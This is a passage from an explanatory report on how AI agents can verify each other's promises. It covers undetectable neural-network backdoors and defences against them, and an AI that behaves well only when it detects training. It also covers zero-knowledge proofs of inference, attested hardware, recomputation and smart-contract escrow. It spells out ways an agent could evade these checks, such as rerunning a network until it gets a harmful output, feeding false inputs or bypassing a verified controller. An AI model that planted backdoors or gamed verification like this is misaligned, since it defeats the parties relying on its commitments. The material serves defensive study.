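*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) shows that a trainer can use any training method and still hide a backdoor from inspectors who have the weights, by obfuscating the network afterwards. Obfuscation here means rewriting a program so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of several equivalent programs it started as. The proof assumes that this kind of obfuscation is possible and that one-way functions exist. The western agent can simply refuse obfuscated networks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also describes the methods as still far from practical.

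The paper's own result applies to networks of any depth, under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random one that compresses n input numbers into far fewer, m. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. Even an inspector with the weights and unlimited computing time can then do little better than guess whether there is a backdoor. The inspector's advantage over guessing is at most roughly √(m/n), leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. If the layer compresses a million numbers into 100, that is on the order of 1%.

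This backdoor, however, lets the trainer change any input a lot while the output hardly changes. That is less useful for betrayal than reversing an answer, though it could make a very unusual input pass for an ordinary one. Honestly trained networks of this kind also have pairs of very different inputs with nearly the same output. The dishonest trainer knows how to find some of these pairs, and the proof assumes that nobody else can do so efficiently.

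Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the 2022 backdoor that relies on lattices. Anyone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the network at least as well as those made with the key. This is only partly reassuring, because honest networks of that type must be about as easy to fool; otherwise the difference would expose the backdoor. An eastern agent with an honest network could therefore look for an input that makes it drain the reservoir, and supply that input at midnight.

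In recent work, backdoored image classifiers reportedly withstood several defences in practice. Testing or an interpretability audit may still catch a cruder backdoor, but a clean result is weaker evidence when the other side has the skill and motive to hide something.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It may be possible to remove a backdoor that nobody can find. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. The defense works by never running the network on the input that might contain the trigger.

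Their introductory example is a program that adds whole numbers modulo n and is wrong for 15% of inputs. If n = 100, only the last two digits count. Suppose someone has corrupted the answer to 7 + 5. Instead of asking for that sum, the user picks a random number, say 40, and asks for 7 + 40, which is 47, and 5 − 40, which is 65. The user then asks for 47 + 65 and gets 12, the right answer. Because the number is random, each question is unlikely to hit a corrupted answer. If errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes a mistake very unlikely.

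The method works because the answer to one addition question is related in a known way to the answers to others. For machine learning, the researchers proved similar results when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a function of a type that includes shallow decision trees. They also assume that the distribution of inputs is known. The network must be accurate on average, which the user can check with a few random samples. The method doesn't require anything else of the network, and the user doesn't need its weights.

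Deciding whether to keep a promise in an unfamiliar situation is unlikely to be such a simple function. The promise "never pump more than half" might be simple enough, but then a filter like the one described earlier would be easier. This approach also protects the western district only if the eastern agent actually runs its network inside the protective procedure.

In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues suggested averaging the network's answers over many slightly altered versions of the input, so that a tiny change can no longer reverse the result. This assumes that the correct answer changes smoothly with the input and that the trigger is smaller than the alterations. An attacker who knows the size of the alterations can use a larger trigger.

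### Catching the trigger when it arrives

The western agent could also have a monitor check each input during the night and stop the pumps if it finds a trigger. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) worked out when a monitor can detect triggers. In their model, an attacker starts with a clean function and is then given a randomly chosen input as the trigger. The attacker produces a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the first on all but a fraction ε of inputs. The defender gets either the clean function with an ordinary input or the altered function with its trigger, and must say which.

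With unlimited computing time, the answer depends on how flexible the class of possible functions is. The VC dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every combination of answers. The defender can almost always succeed if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. For example, the defender can train new functions on small samples of the given function's answers and take their majority answer on the suspicious input. A rare exception rarely appears in a small sample, so the new functions probably won't have it.

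That method takes far too long in general, but some classes have fast defences. A decision tree sends each input through a series of yes-or-no questions to an end point. Only about one random input in a million reaches any given end point 20 questions down, so a rare exception must usually be at the end of a long path. The defender can run the tree once and raise the alarm if the path is unusually long. Christiano and colleagues proved that general circuits of reasonable size have no efficient defence if one-way functions exist and the kind of obfuscation described above is possible.

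All of this depends on the attacker not choosing the trigger. That assumption would hold if the eastern agent had to make its network betray at whatever reading the weather produced, but not if the agent can choose an odd message and send it to its own network. The researchers say an undetectable backdoor would be too easy to make if the attacker could choose the trigger.

They studied backdoors as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates while it sees signs of training and stops when those signs are missing. They note that the analogy is imperfect here too, because the conditions under which such a system misbehaves aren't chosen at random. They also doubt defences that learn a new function, since a similar learning process may have produced the problem. They consider it more promising to examine how a model reaches its answer, as the defence for decision trees does, but they offer few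 examples of such defences.

### Letting the inspector retrain the network

Retraining is another way to remove an exception without finding it. *Proof of Collusion*, an online essay whose author doesn't consider its arguments watertight, proposes that one AI let another retrain it. The second AI would specify the training procedure, and encryption that allows calculations on hidden data would keep the first AI's details private. If the western agent already has the eastern network's weights, the encryption is unnecessary.

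The proposal assumes that training removes the backdoor, but training may not. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. The western agent would notice that the network never changes and could refuse it. A backdoor that survived while the rest of the network changed normally would be more worrying. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor that inspectors can't detect even with the weights could survive in this way.

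Retraining also makes the western agent the trainer, so now the eastern agent has to worry that the network will come back with a new backdoor that favours the west.

The eastern agent could instead prove that it trained the network by an agreed procedure on agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training. The western agent could supply those numbers, or both agents could generate them together. Such proofs take considerably more computation than the training, and they work best when the training procedure is standard. If the network's skill comes from methods that the eastern agent wants to keep secret, that agent has more to lose by agreeing to provide a proof. The two agents might then consider building a clean network from scratch.

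## How can an agent show that the inspected network is the one that acts?

Proofs, interpretability and tests all examine a file, so an agent can pass them with a file that doesn't control its actions. Nisan Stiennon raised this objection in a comment on *Proof of Collusion*. Suppose an AI writes a program like DupocBot, which cooperates only if the other side does. The AI shows the program to another agent and claims "this is my source code". The other agent checks the program and cooperates, and the AI then defects, even though everything the other agent proved about the program was true. Agent A1 has shown that it possesses a trustworthy agent A2, but not that it is A2. Stiennon writes this missing step as A1 == A2.

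In the reservoir example, the western agent only needs to know that the network in the file decides how much water the pumps draw, not whether the eastern agent "is" that network.

### Fixing the file with a hash

The easiest first step is for the eastern agent to publish a cryptographic hash of its weights. A common type of hash turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and finding a second file with the same fingerprint is computationally infeasible. If the western agent hashes the file it inspected and the result matches the published hash, the eastern agent can't later claim that it meant a different network.

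For large networks, a Merkle tree is more convenient. The eastern agent splits the weights into blocks, hashes each block, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. With about a million blocks, there are 20 levels of pairs, so anyone who knows the root can check that a block belongs to the file using only that block and 20 other hashes.

A hash of the weights doesn't cover the agent's instructions or the surrounding software, so those need hashes too. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a single commitment that covers the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and the rule for choosing each word.

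The bigger limitation is that a hash doesn't show which network is running. The eastern agent could publish the hash of a cooperative network, keep that network on a disk and never load it. If the western agent asked for randomly chosen blocks of the file, correct replies would show only that the eastern agent has a copy. The western agent needs evidence that the hashed network produced a particular output.

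### Proving where an output came from

A zero-knowledge proof can provide this evidence. The eastern agent runs its network and attaches a proof that the network with the published fingerprint produces this output when given this input. Unlike formal verification, such a proof covers only one run, so it is feasible for much larger networks.

To construct such a proof, the eastern agent first has to turn the run into a list of equations. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, write the value of each unit j as

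aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ),

where the aᵢ are the values of the units that feed into it, the wᵢⱼ are the weights, and φ is a simple function such as ReLU. The list of all these values is the execution trace. If the equation holds for every unit, and the first values match the input, then the last ones must be the network's true output.

The unit from the start of this report has weights 2 and −3 and inputs 1 and 0.5. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so we double the inputs to 2 and 1. The sum is s = 2 × 2 − 3 × 1 = 1, and ReLU leaves it at y = 1. The prover has to show that s satisfies this equation and that the pair (s, y) appears in a table of ReLU's inputs and outputs, which has entries such as (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). An agent that claimed y = 5 would fail, because (1, 5) isn't in the table.

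Checking every equation separately would take as much work as running the network. Proof systems avoid this by testing random combinations of equations. Multiplying matrices, which is most of what a network does, gives the simplest example. Suppose the prover claims that multiplying two matrices A and B, each with n rows and n columns, gives C. The verifier picks a random list r of n numbers and checks whether

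A(Br) = Cr.

This check takes 3n² multiplications, while computing AB the usual way takes n³. For n = 5,000, that is 75 million instead of 125 billion. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime p, the check misses an error in C with probability at most 1/p. A method called sumcheck extends this idea to long calculations. The verifier then needs only a few combined values of the weights, and the prover can show that these are consistent with the published fingerprint.

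Working with remainders can make a false equation look true. With p = 101, for example, 60 + 60 = 19 passes the check, because 120 leaves a remainder of 19. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about two billion, which some sums in a language model could exceed. The proof therefore also has to show that the values stay in a range where this can't happen.

### How fast are the proofs?

Researchers first proved the outputs of small image classifiers. In 2024, Sun and colleagues introduced zkLLM, which *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes as the first system able to prove the output of a language model with 13 billion weights. The newest systems in the table date from November 2026. They ran on different hardware, so their times aren't strictly comparable.

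| System | Weights in the network | Text covered | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | Under 15 minutes |
| zkPyTorch | 8 billion | 1 token | 150 seconds |
| VerInf | 400 billion | 1,000 tokens | 14.3 hours |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | Just under 4 minutes |

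Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The figure for VerInf comes from Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), which cites Anthropic's technical report.

Anthropic built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. It tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, which uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), each proof is about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 to 21 seconds. Generating a proof takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as processing the same text with ordinary software.

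Sable's proofs are larger, at 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens, but one processor core can check one in 19 seconds. Solberg puts the cost of making one at 6.4 cents. At that price, the cost of a full proof for one night's pumping decision would be trivial, but an agent that makes thousands of small deals a day might find full proofs too expensive.

Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. That would matter if the eastern agent also gave proofs to strangers, but not if it gave them only to a western agent that already has the weights. FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture. Even so, Infobae reports Anthropic's warning that the time a proof takes might leak information about the weights.

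### What exactly does the proof cover?

Both systems prove the output of a version of the network that uses only whole numbers. Ordinary networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. The two versions don't always agree. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Ticong reports a similar problem with FlashProve in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. None of 192 replies written by the original model matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position.

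A company with millions of customers may not want to change the model it serves, but two agents making a deal can do so more easily. The eastern agent can run the whole-number version for the night, as long as the western agent has inspected that version too. If the western agent tested only the original, its evidence about behaviour comes from a slightly different network. The loss in ability seems modest. Solberg found that the whole-number versions of two newer models scored at most 1.7 percentage points lower on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

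How much of the text the proof covers also matters. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the one that follows a given text. If the decision is a single word at the end of the reasoning, "half" or "all", the eastern agent could write the reasoning itself, ending with "the western agent has broken its word, so I will take", let the network add the last word, and still have a valid proof. FlashProve has an option that checks every token of a reply, but this option accepts some tokens that weren't the network's first choice. Sable checks every token the network generates and the rule for when generation stops.

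Some researchers reduce the work of proving by checking only a random part of the calculation. In Anchuri and colleagues' method, the prover first commits to the whole execution trace. The verifier then picks a random path from the output back to the input and checks only the units along it. Proving takes milliseconds instead of minutes. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) instead describes proving a sample of layers, and reports a single run on a model with 70 billion weights.

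These shortcuts suit a customer who suspects that a provider has substituted a cheaper model, because that changes almost every number in the trace. They are less suited to a promise that one altered word can break. At its default settings, Song's method, which works with ordinary floating-point networks, tolerates errors in just under half of the computation or half of the generated tokens. Reducing the tolerance to a tenth requires about 6.6 times as many samples, and a single changed word in a long reply could still go undetected. If a proof covered 20 of a network's 80 layers, chosen at random, it would miss a change confined to one layer three times out of four. The western agent should insist on a complete proof for the text that leads to the pumping order.

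The software that checks the proof also has to be correct. Anthropic's team used the proof assistant Lean to verify FlashProve's protocol and a slow reference verifier. The fast verifier wasn't verified this way, though it gave the same verdict as the slow one on every test proof. Help Net Security adds that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. A capable inspecting agent could write its own verifier instead.

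### Running the network on attested hardware

A trusted execution environment gives similar evidence with much less overhead. It is a protected part of a chip that keeps even the machine's operating system from reading or changing what runs inside. The evidence comes from attestation, which *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) defines as a signed measurement, traceable to the manufacturer, of the software that the hardware loaded at launch. The two agents could use it as follows.

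1. They agree on a program that loads the weights, compares their hash with the published one, runs the network and signs each output. The program creates its signing key inside the protected environment.
2. The western agent sends a fresh random number, so that the eastern agent can't reuse an old report.
3. The chip hashes the program it has loaded. It signs this hash, the random number and the public half of the program's key, using a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
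4. The western agent checks the chip's signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the hash with that of the agreed program. From then on, it can recognise the program's outputs by their signatures.

The overhead is small because the GPU does the same arithmetic as before. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) attributes the overhead mainly to encrypting data that moves between the main processor and the GPU, and to a short delay whenever the GPU starts a task. The network can keep its floating-point numbers, and the agent doesn't have to reveal its weights to whoever relies on the signature. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports running a model with 30 billion weights on a single protected GPU.

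The western agent then has to trust the manufacturer's keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to tampering. Researchers have repeatedly found ways around such protections, particularly when they have physical access to the machine. Cloud customers use these chips mainly to protect their data from the company that runs the machines. In the reservoir example, the eastern agent owns the machine, can spend as long as it likes tampering with it, and gains a season's water if it succeeds. The agents could reduce this risk by putting the machine in a building that neither of them controls.

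Stiennon's own answer to the objection combined protected hardware, secure boot (which lets a machine start only approved software), and audits of chip factories. Stiennon also suggested proofs about the chip designs. These measures are easier to justify if an agent is powerful enough to have its own chips made, though they may seem excessive for two irrigation districts.

A timing test could provide some evidence without the manufacturer's signature. Suppose the western agent writes a program that takes 10 seconds on the genuine chip and at least 20 seconds on any simulation of it. If the right answer arrives after 10.5 seconds, it probably came from a genuine chip with no other software in between. The test requires exact knowledge of the chip and fails if the eastern agent has secretly built something faster.

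### Running the network again

If the western agent already has the weights, it can run its own copy on the input the eastern agent used and compare the outputs. It also needs the random numbers that the surrounding software used to pick each word. Repeating the run takes about as much computation as the original, far less than a proof.

The difficulty is that rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the order of such additions depends on the type of GPU, the software and how many requests the machine is handling at once.

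A tiny difference can decide which of two nearly equally likely words comes next, and that choice changes the rest of the text. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues that ran the same models in 12 hardware and software configurations. Even when they always chose the most likely word, reasoning models diverged on essentially every problem within about the first 100 tokens. An honest eastern agent could therefore fail a simple comparison.

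One solution is to fix the order of additions. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab wrote GPU routines that always add in the same order, however many requests the machine is handling, which makes matrix multiplication about 20% slower. According to *LLM-42* (2026), two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted this approach. *LLM-42* proposes generating text in the usual way, checking it with a deterministic run, and going back whenever the two disagree. Both methods require the two sides to use the same type of GPU. *EigenAI* (2026) also requires an exact match, and argues that even a one-bit difference would make it hard to tell honest disagreement from cheating.

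The other solution is to accept small differences. *TAO* (2025) sets a tolerance for each operation in the network, based on how much rounding could change its result. The western agent could then use different hardware. But if the network scores "half" at 10.00 and "all" at 10.01, and rounding can move each score by 0.02, either word might be an honest result, so a dishonest agent could pick whichever suits it. To guard against this, the western agent could rely only on a network that chose "half" by a clear margin in its tests.

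Checking only a sample of outputs saves work, but it helps only if cheating is penalized. Suppose someone checks one pumping order in 20 after the water has gone, and the eastern agent loses a deposit of F points if caught. By breaking its promise, the agent gains T − R = 2 points and loses F/20 on average, so the deposit has to be more than 40 points. With certain detection, a deposit above 2 was enough. If a deal depends on a single order, checking that order before the pumps start makes more sense.

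If the western agent can't run the network itself, it could also have others do the recomputation. Anchuri and colleagues describe a method that uses two competing servers, at least one of which is honest. If the servers report different outputs, a referee asks for their results halfway through the calculation. If those results differ, the first disagreement is in the first half; otherwise, it is in the second. The referee repeats this on the half with the first disagreement until only one step is left, which it can check itself. For a trillion steps, this takes about 40 rounds.

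### Comparing the methods

The table compares the four methods. A hash alone is of little use here, but the other three methods need either a hash or a copy of the file to establish which network they apply to.

| Method | What the western agent must trust | Cost | Largest network demonstrated | Do the weights stay secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The hash function | Reading the file once | No practical limit | Yes, but the hash doesn't show what is running |
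| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the verifying software | 72–94 times ordinary processing, for FlashProve | 400 billion weights | Yes |
| Trusted execution environment | The chip maker and the machine's physical security | Small, mainly for encrypted transfers | At least 30 billion weights | Yes, if the hardware holds |
| Recomputation | Whoever repeats the run | One more run per output checked | Any that the checker can run | Not from the checker |

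I think recomputation is the natural choice when the western agent has the weights and enough computing power. Proofs and attested hardware are more useful when the eastern agent has shown its weights only to a third party, or when others who haven't seen the weights also have to rely on the promise.

### From the output to the pumps

The western agent can use a hash and one of the other three methods to establish that the inspected network gave a particular output for a particular input. Song notes that a proof shows that someone has a suitable record of the computation, but doesn't show which GPU did what. The eastern agent could run the inspected network, obtain a valid proof that it gave the order "take half", and then use another program to make the pumps take everything. Better proofs about the network don't close this gap, which Clifton described using an example of two robots and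 their buttons.

The agents could fit the pumps with a controller that accepts only orders with a valid proof or signature. Pumps can wait 20 seconds for it to check a proof, though that would be too slow for an agent trading shares. The controller can be much simpler than the network, so both agents could inspect it thoroughly. But Stiennon's objection applies to the controller too, because the western agent has to know that the inspected controller is the one connected to the valves. At some point, someone that agent trusts has to inspect the wiring.

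The inputs can be false too. The eastern agent could tell its network that the western agent refused to commit, and the network would then drain the reservoir, as its conditional promise allows. To prevent this, the western agent can digitally sign its commitment, and the agreed program can pass the signed message to the network. A water gauge could sign its readings as well, but the signature wouldn't show whether somebody had moved the sensor out of the reservoir. Song explicitly says that the proof does not cover whether information from outside tools is true.

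Even with true inputs, the eastern agent might run the network repeatedly and keep the result it wants. If the network chooses its words partly at random and drains the reservoir in 1% of runs, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one such result. The agent could then present a valid proof of that run. Sable makes this harder by deriving the random choices from a number that the other party supplies. The agents would also have to agree on the exact input and allow only one run. Otherwise, the eastern agent could keep rewording the question.

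Evidence about one network also cannot rule out a second system, such as another agent with its own pump. To do that, the western agent would have to watch the reservoir. If it could measure the water continuously and close the outlet itself, it would have much less need to inspect the network.

These problems are worse for water than for digital property. Anyone can dig a channel around a pump controller, but there may be no way to bypass a program that checks the proof if the asset can only be moved through that program.

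## What does a blockchain add?

A reader commenting on Leskelä's survey thought one large network could verify another's commitment. The reader had once believed that this wouldn't matter in practice, because an agent can modify itself or build a successor, but later thought that verifying a network was enough in at least some situations if the agent pre-commits to using that network, for example through a blockchain.

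A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, in blocks linked by cryptographic hashes, so that no single participant can rewrite it undetected. Some blockchains, such as Ethereum, also run smart contracts, programs that hold assets and release them by fixed rules. An agent could deposit money in a contract that identifies a network by its hash and pays out only according to that network's outputs. The contract keeps using that network even if the agent later changes.

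This also avoids Stiennon's objection. An agent that shows someone a trustworthy network normally has to prove that it is that network, but here it only has to give that network control of the money.

### One agreement from deposit to settlement

A smart contract can hold money for compensation, though it can't hold a reservoir. Suppose the eastern agent wants some of the western district's water for its orchards and promises to compensate western farmers fairly for the crops they lose. Once the orchards have the water, the eastern district would gain nothing by paying. "Fairly" is too vague to write as a simple formula, so the agents let a neural network decide the amount.

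1. The agents choose a network that reads a claim and returns a sum between $0 and $100,000. The western agent inspects and tests it.
2. They write a contract that contains the network's hash, the required form of the claim, the deadlines and the rule for accepting an output. Each agent checks that the program on the blockchain is the one they agreed on.
3. The eastern agent deposits $100,000 in a digital currency. The contract has no function for taking it back early. The western agent sees the deposit in the public record and releases the water.
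4. In autumn, the western agent files its claim, with harvest figures signed by a surveyor named in the contract. The contract stores a hash of the claim, so nobody can reword it later, and fixes the random numbers for choosing the network's words.
5. Either agent runs the network on the claim and sends the contract the output, with evidence that it came from the right network and the right claim.
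6. The contract checks the evidence, pays the western district the sum and returns the rest to the eastern district.

The contract also needs rules for when an agent doesn't act. If the western agent never files a claim, the contract returns the deposit. If the western agent files a claim and no valid output arrives in time, the western district gets the whole deposit, so the eastern agent can't avoid paying by doing nothing.

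By autumn the eastern agent may have retrained itself to care only about orchards, but it can't cancel the payment. The western agent still has to predict what the network will award. That is easier than predicting what a whole agent will do, because the network has one narrow task and a fixed input format.

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for similar deals on Ethereum. A client deposits money for a job, a provider submits the work, and an evaluator approves or rejects it. The evaluator can be a contract that checks a zero-knowledge proof, so the standard could support most of the agreement above. But if the evaluator doesn't respond by the deadline, the money goes back to the client, which here would be the eastern agent. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) count this as a gap in *SoK*, their survey of such systems, because an honest provider has no other way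 to get its work accepted.

### Running the network off the chain

Every computer that checks the blockchain repeats each step a contract takes, and users pay fees for those steps. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021) note in *Game theory on the blockchain* that the system also limits how long a contract can run. A language model with 32 billion weights typically needs about 32 billion multiplications for each token, so it has to run off the blockchain, on ordinary hardware. People who rely on the contract then need a reason to trust the output that someone sends back to it.

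A proof gives the strongest reason, but even checking one may require more computation than a contract can do. Checking a FlashProve proof takes an ordinary processor about 20 seconds, while Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds. A second, much smaller proof can show that the first one passes its check. Producing it takes extra computation, but the contract then has much less to check.

With an attestation, the contract only has to check digital signatures, for which it must contain or look up the chip manufacturer's public keys. If someone later extracts a secret key from a chip, they can forge outputs, and a contract that nobody can change will keep accepting them.

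The contract can also accept any output that nobody successfully challenges within a set period. In the forum thread *ERC-8004: Trustless Agents*, a developer describes a system of this kind in which whoever submits a result deposits collateral. If someone disputes the result, the two sides search for the first step where they disagree, as in the method with two competing servers. Each round divides the disputed stretch into eight parts instead of two, so 4 billion steps take 11 rounds instead of 32. A proof about that first disputed step settles the dispute, and the loser forfeits its collateral.

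This works only if two honest parties get exactly the same result, so they need one of the methods for removing rounding differences. It also requires someone with the weights to be watching. The western agent has the weights and a motive to watch, but if it is offline throughout the challenge period, a false result stands.

| Evidence | The contract's work | How a false output could get through | Delay before payment |
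|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Checking the proof, probably a compressed one | A bug in the proof system or the checking program | Minutes or longer, mostly to make the proof |
| Attestation | Checking signatures | A chip that someone has broken into, or a stolen key | Seconds |
| Challenge period | None unless someone objects, then settling one step | Nobody challenges it in time | The whole challenge period |

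*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson et al., 2023) reported that real systems mostly relied on monitoring and penalties. Proofs were slow and had only been made for networks up to about the size of GPT-2. They have since been made for networks with 400 billion weights, so a proof now looks practical for an agreement that needs one output a year.

### A deposit without a named network

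A simpler contract doesn't mention a network at all. The eastern agent promises to take only half the water and deposits F points, which it forfeits if someone detects a breach. As with the spot checks of pumping orders, the average loss has to be at least as large as the gain, T − R. If the probability of detection is d, this means

F ≥ (T − R)/d.

For the standard payoffs and d = 0.1, the deposit must be at least 2/0.1 = 20 points, ten times the gain from the breach. If draining the reservoir were worth 1,001 points, the deposit would have to be at least 9,980. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues warn that monitoring and penalties fall short when payoffs are occasionally enormous, and cite an exploit in April 2023 that cost $20 million.

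Mistaken reports make deposits less attractive. Suppose an honest agent forfeits its deposit with probability a. It then averages R − aF, and the condition becomes

F ≥ (T − R)/(d − a).

With d = 0.1 and a = 0.05, the deposit rises to 40 points. An honest eastern agent loses 0.05 × 40 = 2 points on average, which leaves it with 1. It would get the same from mutual defection, so it has no reason to sign. At the standard payoffs, the scheme is worthwhile only if false alarms are less than half as likely as true alarms.

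The agents also have to decide who gets the forfeited money. If it goes to the western district, the western agent has a reason to fake a breach. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues describe a commitment to destroy the money instead, with the amount set higher than the gain from cheating. Nobody then profits from a false accusation, though the western district gets no compensation for a real breach.

This requires only a reliable way to detect a breach and an eastern agent that will still care about the money, so the western agent doesn't need to see any weights. Like any deterrent, the deposit doesn't protect against accidents.

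### Where the contract's power ends

A contract controls only the assets it holds. It can't stop the pumps or keep the eastern agent from recovering the compensation in other ways, such as charging the western district more to use a canal.

A blockchain also has no direct access to facts such as the size of a harvest or a water level. Someone has to report them, and this source is called an oracle. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes an escrow contract that holds a buyer's payment and uses an oracle only for disputes. A buyer who rejects a delivery deposits an amount equal to the price x, and a seller who contests the rejection does the same. The oracle then decides who was honest, and the loser forfeits their deposit. If the oracle is wrong with probability γ, below one half, anyone who departs from honest behaviour loses at least x(1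 − 2γ). For a $100 item, this is $80 at an error rate of 10%, but only $20 at 40%.

This assumes that the oracle's errors are honest. In ERC-8183, a malicious evaluator can approve or reject anything, and the standard has no procedure for disputes. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) lists ways to corrupt an evaluator, including bribery and secretly running both the evaluator and the provider. A participant in the forum thread *ERC-8183: Agentic Commerce* proposes that evaluators deposit stakes so large that they would lose more than they gained from corruption. But someone then has to report the corruption. Sun, Xiong and colleagues point out more generally that an escrow can work perfectly and still pay on an approval that is weak evidence of the work's quality.

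Some contracts can also change. The reference program for ERC-8183 lets an administrator replace its code and, during a job, raise the platform's fee to as much as 100% of the payment. Schelling's house buyer made a bet with the same weakness. The western agent should check for such powers before it gives up any water.

Even a contract without an administrator depends on the people who run the blockchain. In June 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a contract on Ethereum, and stole more than four million units of Ethereum's currency, then worth about $60 million. Ethereum's community changed the system to undo the theft, and those who objected kept the original version going as Ethereum Classic. A dispute between two irrigation districts is unlikely to prompt a similar change, but a very large dispute might.

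A contract that can't change has the opposite problem, because nobody can repair it. If a new crop disease spreads that summer, the network may attribute all the losses to the missing water. The western agent also has months to use the weights to find a wording that makes the network award the full $100,000, and the eastern agent can't retrain the network to prevent this. Restricting claims to signed figures would make such tricks harder but would also leave less room for judgment.

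The contract could allow a new network if both agents sign. Neither agent could then release itself alone, which is enough for a deal between the two of them. But if they made a joint promise to a third district downstream, they could still agree to break it.

### Who gets to commit first?

A message to a contract takes effect only when a block producer includes it in a block. The producer can see pending messages, choose their order and leave some out. It can also simulate the results and insert its own message just before or after someone else's. The profit from this is called maximal extractable value, or MEV. If the western agent challenges a false output an hour before the deadline, a bribed producer could delay the challenge. A long challenge period helps, because many producers would then have to leave the challenge out.

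The order of messages also matters because one contract can refer to another. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach model a contract as a way for a player to remove some of its own later options. Moving first is never a disadvantage in their model, since a player can always deploy an empty contract. If the second player can deploy a contract too, the first player's contract can depend on its contents, which lets the first player punish the second for choosing the wrong contract.

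A small example shows how this can hurt the other player. Player 2 chooses whether to give player 1 a coin, and player 1 can then set off a nuclear war that would destroy both. Without commitments, player 2 keeps the coin because player 1's threat to start a war isn't believable. If player 1 can first deploy a contract that automatically starts the war unless player 1 gets the coin, player 2 hands it over.

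The Prisoner's Dilemma has a milder version of the problem. Suppose contracts control the pumps and the western agent deploys one first. If the eastern agent then deploys a contract that always takes half, the western contract takes half with probability 0.34 and everything otherwise. If the eastern agent deploys anything else, the western contract takes everything. The eastern agent averages 0.34 × 3 = 1.02 if its contract always takes half, and at most 1 if it deploys anything else. When the eastern contract always takes half, the western agent averages 0.34 × 3 + 0.66 × 5 = 4.32. Programs that read each other could already sustain such lopsided deals, but with contracts, the order of deployment decides which agent benefits.

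Sun, Stephenson and colleagues expect AI agents to compete for this position, for example by flooding the network so that others' commitments don't arrive. They cite experiments in which one learning agent proposed contracts that gave it nearly all the gain from cooperation. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) gives an example with several vendors and one buyer. The first vendor to commit can make its contract depend on the other vendors' contracts and charge the buyer the full amount the item is worth to them.

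Even an escrow that looks safe on its own can be vulnerable. In another design that Landis and Schwartzbach analyze, the seller publishes a hash of a digital item, and both sides make a deposit. The buyer loses its deposit if it rejects an item that matches the hash. Suppose the item is worth $100 to the buyer, the price is $60 and the deposit is $30. The seller can deploy a contract that sends the right item only if the buyer has committed to rejecting it. A buyer that complies gets the item but pays the $60 and loses its deposit, so it gains $10 instead of $40, which is still better than the nothing it would get by refusing.

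The seller earns the same either way, so this attack requires a seller that likes to do harm when it costs nothing. It also works only if both sides can deploy contracts and the seller goes first. The escrow with the oracle resists the attack.

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) proves that if commitments by all players leave a game's outcome unchanged, commitments by only some of them do too. Two agents could therefore test a planned agreement by checking only the case where both can commit, in either order. That check is fast for two players who can see all earlier moves, but infeasible in general. It also covers only the game the agents wrote down, and the eastern agent may have contracts with others that the western agent doesn't know about.

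### What exists for AI agents

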